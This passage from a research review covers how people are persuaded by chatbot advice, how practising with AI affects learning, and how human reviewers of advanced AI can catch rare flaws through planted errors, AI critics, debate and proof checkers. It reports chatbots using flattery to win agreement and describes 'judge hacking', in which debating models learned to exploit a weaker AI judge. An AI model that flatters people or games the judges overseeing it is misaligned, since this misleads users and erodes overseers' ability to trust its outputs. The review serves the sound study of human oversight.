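In the fifth conversation, people switched to a human adviser's answer 65% of the time when it was right and 33% when it was wrong. For the chatbot, the figures were 78% and 63%. People were therefore better at telling right advice from wrong with human advisers (d' of about 0.8) than with the chatbot (about 0.4), though this difference could be due to chance. The comparison partly answers the objection to the Lahore trial that wrong advice from a colleague misleads people too. Wrong advice from humans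 did mislead people here, but less often than wrong advice from the chatbot. However, these human advisers were not experts, and a senior doctor might be as persuasive as the chatbot.

To find out what made the advisers persuasive, the researchers had a language model label 3,563 conversations for features such as flattery, mathematical arguments and appeals to authority. Flattery was most closely associated with success. If the chatbot flattered someone in its first message, the odds that they would switch to its answer were about 2.5 times as high. For someone who otherwise had a 50% chance of switching, that would mean a chance of about 71%.

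The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused people to switch. The chatbot might have flattered people who already seemed open to persuasion, although the analysis adjusted for the length of their opening message and whether it expressed disagreement. Flattery also isn't essential to persuasion. GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations in the last experiment, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 in the earlier experiments on the same questions. GPT-5 still persuaded 90% of people in the fifth conversation when it had a good record. A lesson on resisting flattery would therefore leave people open to much of a chatbot's influence.

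Nobody paid people for right answers, and they might have been more careful if they had stood to lose something. They also had only five short conversations, all in one session, so the experiments can't show what people learn about a chatbot over months of use.

### Missed alarms and false diagnoses

An older experiment compared hearing about an aid's failures with experiencing them. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised the alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. The students could also look up the readings themselves, and had spent four hours learning to find faults without the aid.

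All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For half of them, the aid also failed to raise the alarm for two of the ten faults during training. They had to record every fault they noticed, and after each practice period the experimenter told them how they had done.

During the test, the aid again missed a fault. 80% of the students who had only heard about failures didn't notice it in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms. When the aid missed another fault later, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group apparently learned from one failure during the test what the others had learned in training, but in a real spacecraft that failure could have been fatal.

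Near the end of the test, the aid gave a false diagnosis. Across both groups, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, and having experienced missed alarms made no difference. The students had learned to watch for faults when the aid was silent, but not to question its diagnosis when it raised an alarm. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite result. Students who had seen false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't monitor the system more closely between alarms.

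Students who caught the false diagnosis had generally been more careful with earlier faults, looking up 89% of the readings they needed to verify the aid's diagnosis, compared with 49% for those who followed the false one. But about a fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had looked up every reading they needed to prove the aid wrong. A lesson that only taught people to look things up would not have helped these students, because they misjudged the evidence they already had.

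With so few students, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on false diagnoses. Still, Bahner and colleagues advise trainers to let people experience failures of every function they will rely on. If the same holds for chatbots, a student who has caught invented references may not get better at noticing real references that don't support the claim, which were the more common problem in the Australian law reports. A course would then need to include both kinds of error and tell students after each exercise which errors they missed.

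## Practising with an AI assistant and being tested without it

In the Estonian trial, students who suspected a wrong answer often couldn't solve the puzzle themselves, so they had no good way to check the answer. People develop such skills largely through practice, and may develop them less when an AI does the work for them. To find out, researchers have let people practise with an AI and then tested them without it.

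### Maths practice with two kinds of chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these experiments, with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked on practice problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

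The school places most students in classes at random, and the researchers assigned whole classes to one of three ways of practising. The first group had only their textbook and notes. The second could also use a chatbot that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 and worked much like ChatGPT. The third had a version instructed to give hints but never the full solution. Teachers had given this version the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

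An early version of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports the effects on students' scores, adjusted for their earlier grades and other differences.

| Way of practising | Practice score | Exam score, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Unrestricted chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Hint-giving chatbot | 65% | 32% |

The unrestricted chatbot raised practice scores by about half but lowered exam scores by 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval: about 1 to 10 points), or 17% of the textbook group's average. The hint-giving chatbot more than doubled practice scores and left exam scores almost unchanged, with a confidence interval from a 3-point loss to a 2-point gain.

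Students seem to have copied from the unrestricted chatbot without checking much. Their most common message was a request for the answer. When the researchers asked the chatbot for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. On problems it always solved correctly, students using it scored an estimated 36 points higher in practice than students with textbooks. On problems where its reasoning was always wrong, they scored about 9 points lower. Its arithmetic errors lowered scores about as much as its reasoning errors, although high school students should find arithmetic errors easier to catch.

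The chatbot's errors don't seem to explain the lower exam scores. If they had misled students, scores should have suffered most on exam problems similar to those the chatbot got wrong, but the researchers found no clear sign of this for errors in reasoning. More likely, students who copied answers missed the practice they needed. In that case, a more accurate chatbot would not necessarily protect students' learning.

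Unlike the unrestricted chatbot, the hint-giving chatbot had the correct solutions to work from and withheld solutions from students. The experiment can't fully separate the effects of these two differences. Students who received hints were no better prepared for the exam than students who used a textbook, though they thought they had done better. Students with the unrestricted chatbot didn't notice that they had learned less.

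The exam came right after the practice, so it didn't measure how much students remembered weeks later. It also tested whether they could solve problems, not whether they could spot errors in someone else's solution. Still, people who can't solve a problem will usually find it harder to see where an AI has gone wrong.

### A month of conversations about fake news

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, studied a task closer to checking an AI's claims. In three sessions, two weeks apart, they asked 67 British and American adults to judge whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake.

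In each session, participants first judged four items alone. They then judged the same items again after discussing them with a GPT-4o chatbot that searched the web and argued for the correct verdict. Finally, they judged four new items without the chatbot. The researchers had already removed the six items that the chatbot misjudged, so participants had little reason to learn to question it.

The conversations raised accuracy on the items discussed by about 21 percentage points. When participants started a conversation with the wrong verdict, they changed it 81% of the time. But their accuracy on new items straight after the conversations was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the decline was on fake items. Participants seem to have become worse at telling fake items from real ones, rather than just readier to believe the news, because they didn't accept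 noticeably more of the real items.

The cause is uncertain because no comparison group did the same task for a month without the chatbot, a limitation Rani and colleagues acknowledge. Participants may have grown bored, or the later items may have been harder to judge.

Accuracy at the start of each session fell less, by 6.8 points over the month, with a confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7. The researchers suggest that people did worse immediately after using the chatbot because they were tired or had come to depend on it, and then partly recovered between sessions. But a rough calculation shows that the gap between the two declines could be due to chance. The study provides no evidence that the conversations taught people to recognise fake news, and only weak evidence that they did lasting harm.

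After conversations in which the chatbot had asked guiding questions, people did better on fake items without its help (correlation of 0.29, p = 0.047), although they were slightly less accurate during those conversations. This fits the idea that hints teach more than answers, but the researchers examined up to 21 features of the conversations, so they would expect about one such result by chance.

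The researchers also sorted participants into five types by how their comments changed over the month. One participant admitted to being "fairly passive" while the chatbot did the fact-checking. The paper uses this comment as an example of two types, people who grew more sceptical of the AI and people who grew dependent on it, so the types are less distinct than they sound.

### A statistics course with rules for using AI

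Bastani and colleagues changed the chatbot to stop students from copying, whereas Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Access*, tried to change the students' habits. In a four-week summer course on probability and statistics at the University of Tehran, they divided 50 students into three groups with similar first-week scores. One group practised without AI, one could use GPT-4o mini freely, and one used the same model after training on how to learn from it.

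The trained students saw examples of good and bad prompts and received weekly reminders. The researchers told them to ask the model for reasoning before answers, request one hint at a time, test themselves and verify the model's output. Everyone took the quizzes and the final exam without AI. The exam came two weeks after the last quiz.

| Group | Last practice assignment | Last quiz, without AI | Final exam, without AI |
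|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.5 | 50.1 | 56.0 |
| Unrestricted AI | 66.0 | 56.8 | 56.2 |
| Guided AI | 51.8 | 73.3 | 70.4 |

Students with unrestricted AI did best on the last practice assignment, while those with guidance did best on the quiz and exam. On the exam, the guided group scored 14 points higher than the group without AI, but the confidence interval runs from 3 points lower to 31 points higher. Only 37 students completed enough of the course to be included in the analysis.

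The way the researchers formed the final groups also favours the guided one. After reading the chat records, but before looking at the results, they moved two trained students who had ignored the rules into the unrestricted group, and two untrained students who had behaved as the rules recommend into the guided group. But students who use a chatbot thoughtfully may be better students anyway. Suppose that all four were in the final analysis, which had 12 students in each of these groups, and that the two who joined the guided group scored 30 points higher than the two who left it. The swap would then account for 10 of the 14 points between the guided and unrestricted groups. Amanlou and colleagues don't report exam results for the original groups.

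The training did little to make students check the model's answers. Raters found signs of critical evaluation in 41% of the guided group's chat records and 30% of the unrestricted group's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These percentages appear to describe the groups after the four students had moved, which would make the training look more effective than it was. Students did ask for reasoning and hints more often, as advised. Telling students to check answers may therefore be less effective than giving them a task they can't complete without checking.

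### Making people think before they see the answer

One way to require some thought is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that this reduces over-reliance. Consistent with this, doctors in the skin study deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion first. But people who rely less on an AI while using it may still not learn anything they could use later.

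In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), Gajos and Mamykina tested learning in three experiments where people judged the nutrients in meals. As Trattner summarises the results, people learned from the AI's explanations when it gave no recommendation, and from a correct explanation that followed their own answer. But when they answered first and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation, they learned no more than people who were only told whether they were right. The recommendation may have left them little reason to work through the explanation.

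Making people judge first didn't appear to help them learn in a later experiment either. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026), 552 American adults practised on ten health claims. Some saw the AI's verdict and explanation straight away. Others saw evidence and had to record their own judgement before the AI gave the same verdict and explanation. A third group practised with sources instead of AI.

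About eight days later, 474 of the participants judged 16 new claims using evidence but no AI. The odds of a correct judgement were 21% lower for people who had judged first than for people who had seen the verdict first. The confidence interval ran from 38% lower to slightly higher. If the verdict-first group had judged 70% of the claims correctly, the judge-first group would have judged about 65% correctly (range 59% to 70%).

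Trattner calls the comparison inconclusive because it shows neither a clear difference nor that the groups were practically equal. But the interval almost rules out a benefit from judging first. The result applies to an AI that was always right, and the groups also differed in how often they could revise their answers and how much feedback they got. If the AI had sometimes been wrong, people who judged first might have learned more from noticing its mistakes.

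Other studies show that using an AI doesn't always harm learning. Trattner cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which people performed better with an AI on a series of linked decisions and did neither better nor worse afterwards without it. In another, by Buçinca and colleagues, people chose better exercise recommendations on their own after seeing explanations that contrasted the right choice with a likely misconception. However, in an observational study of colonoscopies, doctors working without AI found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over the same period might explain that decline.

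### A theory of what checking teaches

In *Verification Learning Theory*, published in October 2026, Trattner proposes a theory of when practice with an AI leaves people able to judge claims alone. Nobody has tested the theory yet. It applies to lessons in which people judge a claim against evidence, with an AI's verdict available, and then read another source's correct explanation, which names the rule that settles the question.

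Suppose someone claims that a sports drink improves the performance of adults who don't exercise regularly. The only evidence is a trial in which trained athletes performed better with the drink. The relevant rule is that a finding may not hold for people unlike those in the study, so the right response is to withhold judgement.

If the task is to say whether the evidence supports the claim, a learner can copy the AI's verdict that the evidence is insufficient. Trattner calls this task copyable. A different task asks which change to the trial would alter the right response:

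- The participants are adults who don't exercise regularly.
- The participants are younger trained athletes.
- The trial lasts ten weeks instead of eight.
- The researchers measure performance on a cycling test instead of a running test.

Only the first change would make a difference, because the trial would then support the claim. The AI's verdict doesn't include this answer, so the learner has to compare the people in the trial with the people in the claim. Trattner calls such tasks "check-requiring". In the theory, a check is any real attempt to apply the relevant rule before reading the explanation, even if the attempt fails.

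According to the theory, people learn mainly from checking the AI's answers, and they learn the same amount from a check whatever prompted it. When a task lets people copy the AI's answer, they can choose whether to check it, and they check less often if they think the AI is reliable. They may therefore learn less from an AI that is always right than from one that makes mistakes. A task that requires checking removes this disadvantage, because even people who trust the AI completely have to check.

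To describe how trust changes during practice, Trattner uses a weighted average:

perceived reliability = (κρ₀ + m) ÷ (κ + n)

Here ρ₀ (rho) is the reliability people have been told to expect, and κ (kappa) is the weight they give that information, expressed as a number of cases. They have seen *n* verdicts, and *m* of them were right.

Suppose a teacher says that an AI is right 80% of the time, and a student treats this as equivalent to having seen the AI get 8 out of 10 cases right. If its next 20 verdicts are all right, perceived reliability rises to (8 + 20) ÷ (10 + 20), or 93%. The student now expects an error in one case out of 15 instead of one in five, and so checks less. If 4 of the 20 verdicts had been wrong, perceived reliability would have stayed at 80%.

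A warning therefore loses its effect if people's experience never confirms it. The effect lasts longer if people give the warning more weight. With a weight of 30 cases, for example, perceived reliability would rise only to 88%. The formula also suggests that the usual notice that a chatbot can make mistakes will soon have little effect, because it gives no error rate and users mostly see right answers.

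### Predictions and rival explanations

The theory's central prediction is that people who practise with an AI that makes no mistakes will check its answers more if they are warned that it does make mistakes, and so judge new claims better months later. The warning should have this effect when people can complete the task by copying the AI's answers, but make no difference when the task already requires them to check.

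Trattner simulated the theory with 1,000 sets of assumptions about how people check, learn and forget. The table gives typical results for simulated learners tested 90 days after practice.

| Practice | Claims checked | Gain in later accuracy over the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Copyable task, AI always right and described as such | 16% | – |
| Copyable task, AI described as fallible but never wrong | 40% | 2.4 points |
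| Copyable task, AI described as fallible and sometimes wrong | 57% | 3.6 points |
| Check-requiring task, AI always right | 100% | 5.8 points |

These numbers follow from the simulation's assumptions and are not evidence about people. The gains also varied widely. For example, the gain from the task that required checking ranged from 1.3 to 13.9 points in the middle 80% of simulations. Trattner considers the predicted gain from a warning alone the riskiest prediction, because earlier research on automated aids found that experiencing a failure protected people better than a warning did.

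The closest rival explanation is that doubt also makes people check more thoroughly, or read the explanation afterwards more carefully. If so, the warning should help even when the task requires a check. Another possibility is that hearing about errors only makes people more suspicious. They would then reject more supported claims as well as more unsupported ones, which is a change in response bias. If people learn only from mistakes they encounter, a warning about an AI that never errs should have no effect. If any extra effort helps, then an equally long task in which people can still copy the answer should help too, as should practice with one rule when they later need another.

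A clear benefit from the warning in the task that requires checking would count against Trattner's strict version of the theory and favour the idea that doubt makes people think more deeply. Evidence that the warning lowered people's trust but didn't help in the copyable task would also count against the theory. Trattner adds that a failed prediction counts only if people believed the warning and made a real attempt at the tasks. Researchers should decide how to measure both before they see the results, or they could explain away any failure.

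Even a good experiment might not settle the main dispute. Researchers would need about 530 people in each group to show that the warning makes less than 2 points of difference on the task that requires checking. But in the simulations, the warning typically added only 0.9 points on that task even when doubt doubled how much people learned from each check and explanation, so a 2-point margin would not rule out that effect. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 2,100 people per group.

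The existing evidence only partly fits the theory. Turkish students could copy from the unrestricted chatbot more easily than from the hint-giving one, and only the unrestricted one harmed their exam results. Trattner's own health-claim study fits less well. Having to judge a claim before seeing the AI's verdict should have made people check more often, but they seemed to do no better eight days later. The theory could still be right if both groups checked about equally often, or if the AI's explanations didn't teach a general rule.

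The theory also does not cover much of everyday chatbot use, in which nobody gives a correct explanation after each answer. Jones and colleagues found that people without such feedback may not even learn that a chatbot is unreliable.

### Measuring what AI-assisted checking leaves behind

In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, which first appeared in August 2026, Trattner also proposes a standard way to run such experiments. Participants first judge some claims without AI. A lottery then assigns them to one of four activities:

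- They see the AI's verdict before making their own judgement.
- They examine evidence and record a judgement before seeing the AI's verdict.
- They practise judging similar claims without AI.
- They spend the same amount of time on something unrelated.

Straight after practice, those who used the AI judge new claims with its help available on some and not on others, at random. A week or two later, everyone judges another set of new claims without AI. The design gives two results:

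transfer effect = later accuracy after AI practice − later accuracy after the comparison activity

tool-removal cost = accuracy with AI just after practice − accuracy without it at the same point

The second name is misleading, as Trattner acknowledges, because the measure reflects how much the AI helps at the time and doesn't show that people have lost any skill.

In Trattner's example, people who practised with AI and people who practised without it both later judge 70% of claims correctly, while people who did something unrelated judge 60% correctly. The transfer effect is therefore zero compared with ordinary practice, but 10 points compared with no practice. If the AI also raises accuracy by 20 points while people are using it, most of that gain disappears when they stop, which Trattner calls "verification on loan". The people who practised with AI have still learned something, but a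 study without the group that did something unrelated would not show this.

The first test after practice can itself teach people something, so Trattner suggests that a random half of each group skip it to let researchers measure the effect of practice alone. The test should also mix questions with and without AI help. In the health-claim study, the AI helped with the first four questions but not the last four. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 69.2% among people who had seen the AI's verdict first during practice, and from 92.1% to 64.3% among those who had first judged the claims themselves. Tiredness may have caused part of both declines, because the questions without AI help came last.

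None of the experiments with maths students, news readers or statistics students meets all of these requirements. The Turkish experiment had a comparison group but no delayed test, and Rani and colleagues had no comparison group. The Tehran course had a comparison group and a delayed test, but didn't assign students at random.

Trattner's final test measures whether people can judge claims alone, but people who review AI output can see the AI's answer. Someone could do well alone and still accept a wrong answer that an AI states confidently. For studies of error detection, Trattner recommends varying whether the AI is right and reporting responses to right and wrong advice separately. Researchers could add such a test after the delay, using an AI that participants hadn't practised with, to find out whether the skill transfers.

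## Training people who review the work of advanced AI

Most of the learners described so far checked answers for their own use. Reviewers judge AI output for other people who will rely on it, or for developers who use the judgements to train a model. Some rate chatbot answers, some check AI-written code, and some decide whether an AI's calculation or proof is sound.

In a classroom exercise, perhaps half of the answers are wrong, and the teacher knows which ones. A reviewer of advanced AI, however, may read dozens of sound outputs between flawed ones, and the work may be too hard for the reviewer to do alone.

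Earlier reviewers may also have made the remaining flaws harder to see. Developers train a chatbot on human feedback by having people rate its answers, then adjusting the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. If the raters can't see a certain kind of mistake, answers that contain it score as well as correct ones, or better if the mistake makes them more convincing.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) describe "judge hacking", in which a model learns to exploit a judge's biases. They cite an experiment in which AI models trained by debating in front of a weaker AI judge. Accuracy on mathematical reasoning rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

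### When one output in fifty is flawed

Suppose that 20 of an AI's 1,000 outputs are flawed. A reviewer catches 80% of the flawed outputs and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. That is a d' of about 2.1, compared with 0.6 for the people who followed a chatbot's advice in Shaw and Nave's laboratory. The reviewer raises this many flags:

20 × 80% + 980 × 10% = 16 + 98 = 114

Only 16 of the 114 flags (14%) are correct, so whoever follows them up will find nothing wrong six times out of seven and may stop taking them seriously. The review still helps, because only 4 of the 886 outputs that pass are flawed, which is less than 0.5%, down from 2%.

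The reviewer makes 102 mistakes, while accepting everything would result in 20, so it would be better not to review if a false flag did as much harm as a missed flaw. Review is worthwhile only if a missed flaw does at least six times as much harm as a false flag, before counting the reviewer's time.

The same reviewer could flag more readily or less readily. The table shows what would happen at different thresholds if discrimination stayed the same.

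| Share of flaws caught | Flaws caught | False flags | Share of flags that are correct | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 310 | 6% | 311 |
| 80% | 16 | 98 | 14% | 102 |
| 50% | 10 | 16.5 | 38% | 26.5 |
| 22% | 4.4 | 1.9 | 70% | 17.5 |

In the last row, the reviewer makes the fewest mistakes possible at this level of discrimination but misses almost four-fifths of the flaws. A reviewer who only tries to be right as often as possible will therefore let most flaws through.

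Better discrimination makes a large difference. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in a Swedish breast-screening trial with almost 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support caught 80.5% of cancers and wrongly recalled only about 1.5% of healthy women. That is about 6 correct recalls and 15 false ones per 1,000 women, so about three recalls in ten were correct, even though cancer was rarer than the flaws in our example.

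### Why people miss rare flaws

Psychologists have studied how well people spot rare targets mainly by using pictures. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a simulated baggage check in which people missed four times as many targets when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* (Association for Psychological Science) reports that players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

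The rarity of a target apparently affects how readily people say "nothing there" more than how well they can tell whether it is there. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons between rare and common targets from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's response bias shifted towards "nothing there" by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Their ability to tell whether a target was present did not change significantly. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. Professionals such as radiologists did not differ reliably from novices.

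Eye-tracking studies show part of how this happens. When targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and decide sooner that there is no target, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

Feedback can make the problem worse. The shift was larger in studies that told people after every picture whether they were right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. These studies may have differed from the others in other ways, but Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments on road hazards and cancerous blood cells in which the shift appeared only with feedback. A reviewer who keeps learning that the AI was right may relax, much as people who had seen a chatbot be right four times went along with its first wrong answer.

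Some obvious remedies for missing rare targets have had disappointing results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven experiments that tried remedies including making people answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare ones, and these also increased false alarms. Later studies have had mixed results on whether a second searcher helps. Chen and Howe note that when one person misses a target, the other tends to miss it too, so two reviewers may catch far fewer flaws than their separate catch rates suggest.

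Checking code or a proof differs from looking for a gun in a picture because a reviewer can follow the argument line by line, and the flaw may be an omission, such as a missing test. The same shift in response bias seems likely when people review text, but these experiments don't show it.

### Planting flaws among real work

Many airports use threat image projection software to show screeners threats more often. The software adds an X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, records whether the screener notices it and gives feedback. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these fake threats. At many airports, European rules require screeners who catch too few of them to retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

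The planted threats have to look real, or screeners may learn to spot the fakes instead of real threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images. About a third looked unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. The share was 65% when the threat was among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was in a bag. Planted flaws in AI output could also look fake if their style differs from the surrounding text, or if they are mistakes the model would never make.

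Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested planted targets on students searching for a letter among similar-looking ones. In one experiment, 81 students looked for a T or an O, each present on 10% of the screens. The researchers then added 50 screens with planted targets to 150 ordinary ones. On the ordinary screens, the share of targets found rose from 68.7% to 74.4%, and false alarms stayed below 2%.

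Most of the gain was for the letter that appeared more often among the planted targets. Students found 8 percentage points more of that letter and 3 points more of the other, though the 3-point gain could be due to chance. In another experiment, the students did no better on a letter that the researchers never planted. Eye tracking showed that students looked at about as many items as before, but looked first at items that resembled the letter they had met most often, which may explain these results.

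Planting only one kind of flaw could therefore leave reviewers unprepared for other kinds. Someone who keeps finding planted arithmetic errors may check every sum and overlook an unjustified assumption. Similarly, missed alarms in training did not prepare students in the spacecraft simulation for a false diagnosis.

Planting targets helped students whether or not they received feedback on them, probably because it made targets seem more common. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, since without it someone who misses a planted target won't know it was there.

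Some evidence comes from professionals too. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study in which airport screeners worked through five sets of images. Threats were common only in the fourth set. The screeners were better at catching them there, and the improvement carried over to the fifth set, when threats were rare again. Becker and colleagues also cite a report that detection was better at airports that had adopted threat image projection than at those that hadn't, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

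Whether planting improves discrimination is less clear. Chen and Howe compared it with having two people check every image, which takes about the same amount of work. Planting raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In their more realistic experiment, people looked for simulated tumours, and planting led them to find more targets but also raise more false alarms. Chen and Howe found no convincing gain in discrimination and advised against a clinical trial, but they could have missed a modest gain because only about 14 people did the first round of checking in each experiment. They also describe two earlier studies, of baggage screeners and cervical cancer screeners, in which bursts of frequent targets did improve discrimination.

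Lowering the threshold for flagging can be useful even if reviewers get no better at telling flawed outputs from sound ones. In the example with 1,000 outputs, a reviewer who went from catching half of the flaws to catching 80% would find six more and raise about 80 more false flags. That is worthwhile if a missed flaw does at least 14 times as much harm as a false flag, as it might in hospital software.

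Planting flawed outputs also takes up reviewers' time. Raising the share of flawed outputs from 2% to 25% would mean adding about 307 planted ones to the 1,000 real ones. Planting fewer would save time but give a poor measure of each person's skill. With only 20 planted flaws, a reviewer who catches 80% on average could easily score from 60% to 95%. Afterwards, the review system must remove every planted output so that nobody relies on it or trains a model with it.

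Even realistic planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones if training has left a model mainly with mistakes that reviewers overlook. Real mistakes that reviewers missed but that were found later would make better test material.

### Help from AI critics and debates

Reviewers who can't judge a piece of work alone can ask another AI to criticise it. In an experiment described in *FindTheFlaws* (2025), people who saw an AI's criticisms found about 50% more flaws in summaries than people working alone. But AI critics also invent problems, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out. If a critic invented a problem in a tenth of the sound outputs in our example, it would raise 98 false alarms, which the reviewer would have to recognise as false.

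In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The hope is that a false answer will be hard to defend against an equally capable opponent. Carro and colleagues tested this by asking people recruited online to choose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technical development.

Participants chose which of two statements was correct, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Another group instead questioned a single AI adviser that argued for either the right or the wrong statement. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft, which was the correct answer, or only supported exploratory research. About half of the participants began with a mistaken belief about their topic, such as that supersonic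 aircraft had never existed.

| What people did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioned a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |

The 16-point gain in the first row is statistically significant, but it overstates the benefit of debate because part of it comes from an unusually low starting score. Judging by the percentages, 53 of 92 people were right after reading, and a group that size guessing at random would do at least that well about one time in eleven.

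Combining the three groups that read debates gives a better estimate. Their accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, which is clearly better than guessing but still leaves two answers in five wrong. The evidence that debate beats a single adviser is weaker, since the gap between their final scores (57.6% for debate and 48.8% for a single adviser) could easily be due to chance.

People's confidence gave some indication of which judgements to trust. When people were at least 85% confident after a debate, they were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgements in the same analysis. Only 28% of judgements reached that level of confidence, so most would still need another check.

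Combining judgements also helped. When Carro and colleagues counted the votes in each group and gave more weight to confident people, 65.3% of the group decisions were right. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Panels of three identical AI judges did worse when they had to agree on an answer. Each reviewer on a team should therefore record a verdict before the team discusses the case.

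It is unclear whether AI judges can replace human ones. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who read debates judged 70.1% of claims about COVID-19 correctly, compared with 78.5% for AI judges imitating people with various backgrounds and beliefs. But an AI may already know the facts, in which case its accuracy is weak evidence of how well it would judge work beyond its knowledge. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debates significantly improved GPT-5.2's accuracy, from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance.

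These experiments changed the help people received rather than their skill. Each participant in Carro and colleagues' study judged a single debate, so nobody could improve with practice. Participants also chose between two statements, one of which was always right, whereas reviewers usually judge one piece of work, which is usually sound.

### Experts, answer keys and proof checkers

Hiring experts is not enough, because wrong AI suggestions can mislead them too. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated about 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. The accuracy of the least experienced fell from 80% to 20%.

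Experts can also reject work that is better than their own. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a leading specialist up to about a day without AI. The specialists who supplied the problems also supplied the solutions used as the answer key.

At first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to have got several problems wrong. When the researchers rechecked these problems with the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. After the corrections, all of these answers from Astra were correct, and its final score was 49 out of 50. Without the recheck, Astra would have lost points for correct answers. In training, the same mistake would teach a model to repeat an expert's error, and a reviewer who got feedback from the uncorrected answer key would learn to reject good work.

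The researchers found these errors because the specialists' answers differed from the model's. If both had made the same mistake, their answers would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to check them. Anyone who builds a test for reviewers should therefore have a second expert independently solve at least some of the problems, including those where the AI's answer matches the key.

*TheoPhysEval* also shows how to make difficult work easier to check. An algebraic result can be written in many equivalent forms, so Chandra and colleagues gave the agents specific values to put into their formulas and compared the resulting numbers. A reviewer can do the same with a calculation too long to follow. A matching number doesn't prove that every step was right, but it is hard to get by luck.

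A careful reader could catch some of the mistakes by rereading the question. Two models used formulas for five-dimensional space in a problem about four dimensions. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 took its starting data from a research paper, although the question specified different data. Mistakes like these would be good examples to imitate when planting flaws, because they fit smoothly into otherwise competent work.

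In mathematics and some programming, software can check the steps. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, axioms and earlier results. The AI results that Chandra and colleagues cite include solutions to famous problems about fluid flow and percolation (how connected paths form in a random network), and both have formal proofs. Anyone who trusts the checker can know that the conclusion follows without reading thousands of lines of argument.

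Even when software has checked an AI's proof, a person still has to read the statement that was proved. Suppose an AI proves that a sorting program always returns a list in ascending order. The proof can be valid even if the program deletes every item, because an empty list counts as being in order. The statement should also have required the program to return the same items it received. Reviewers need practice in noticing what a formal statement leaves out. This is a much smaller task than checking the proof, but the software can't do it for them.

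### A training programme in seven steps

Every step in this programme comes from another kind of work, because none of the experiments above involved training professional reviewers of advanced AI. Nobody has tested the steps together.

1. Choose people who know the subject, and teach them more of it. In the Estonian trial, students who rejected a wrong answer found the right one little more often than by guessing. Those were school puzzles, and for work beyond any expert's ability, subject knowledge will only help with parts of it.

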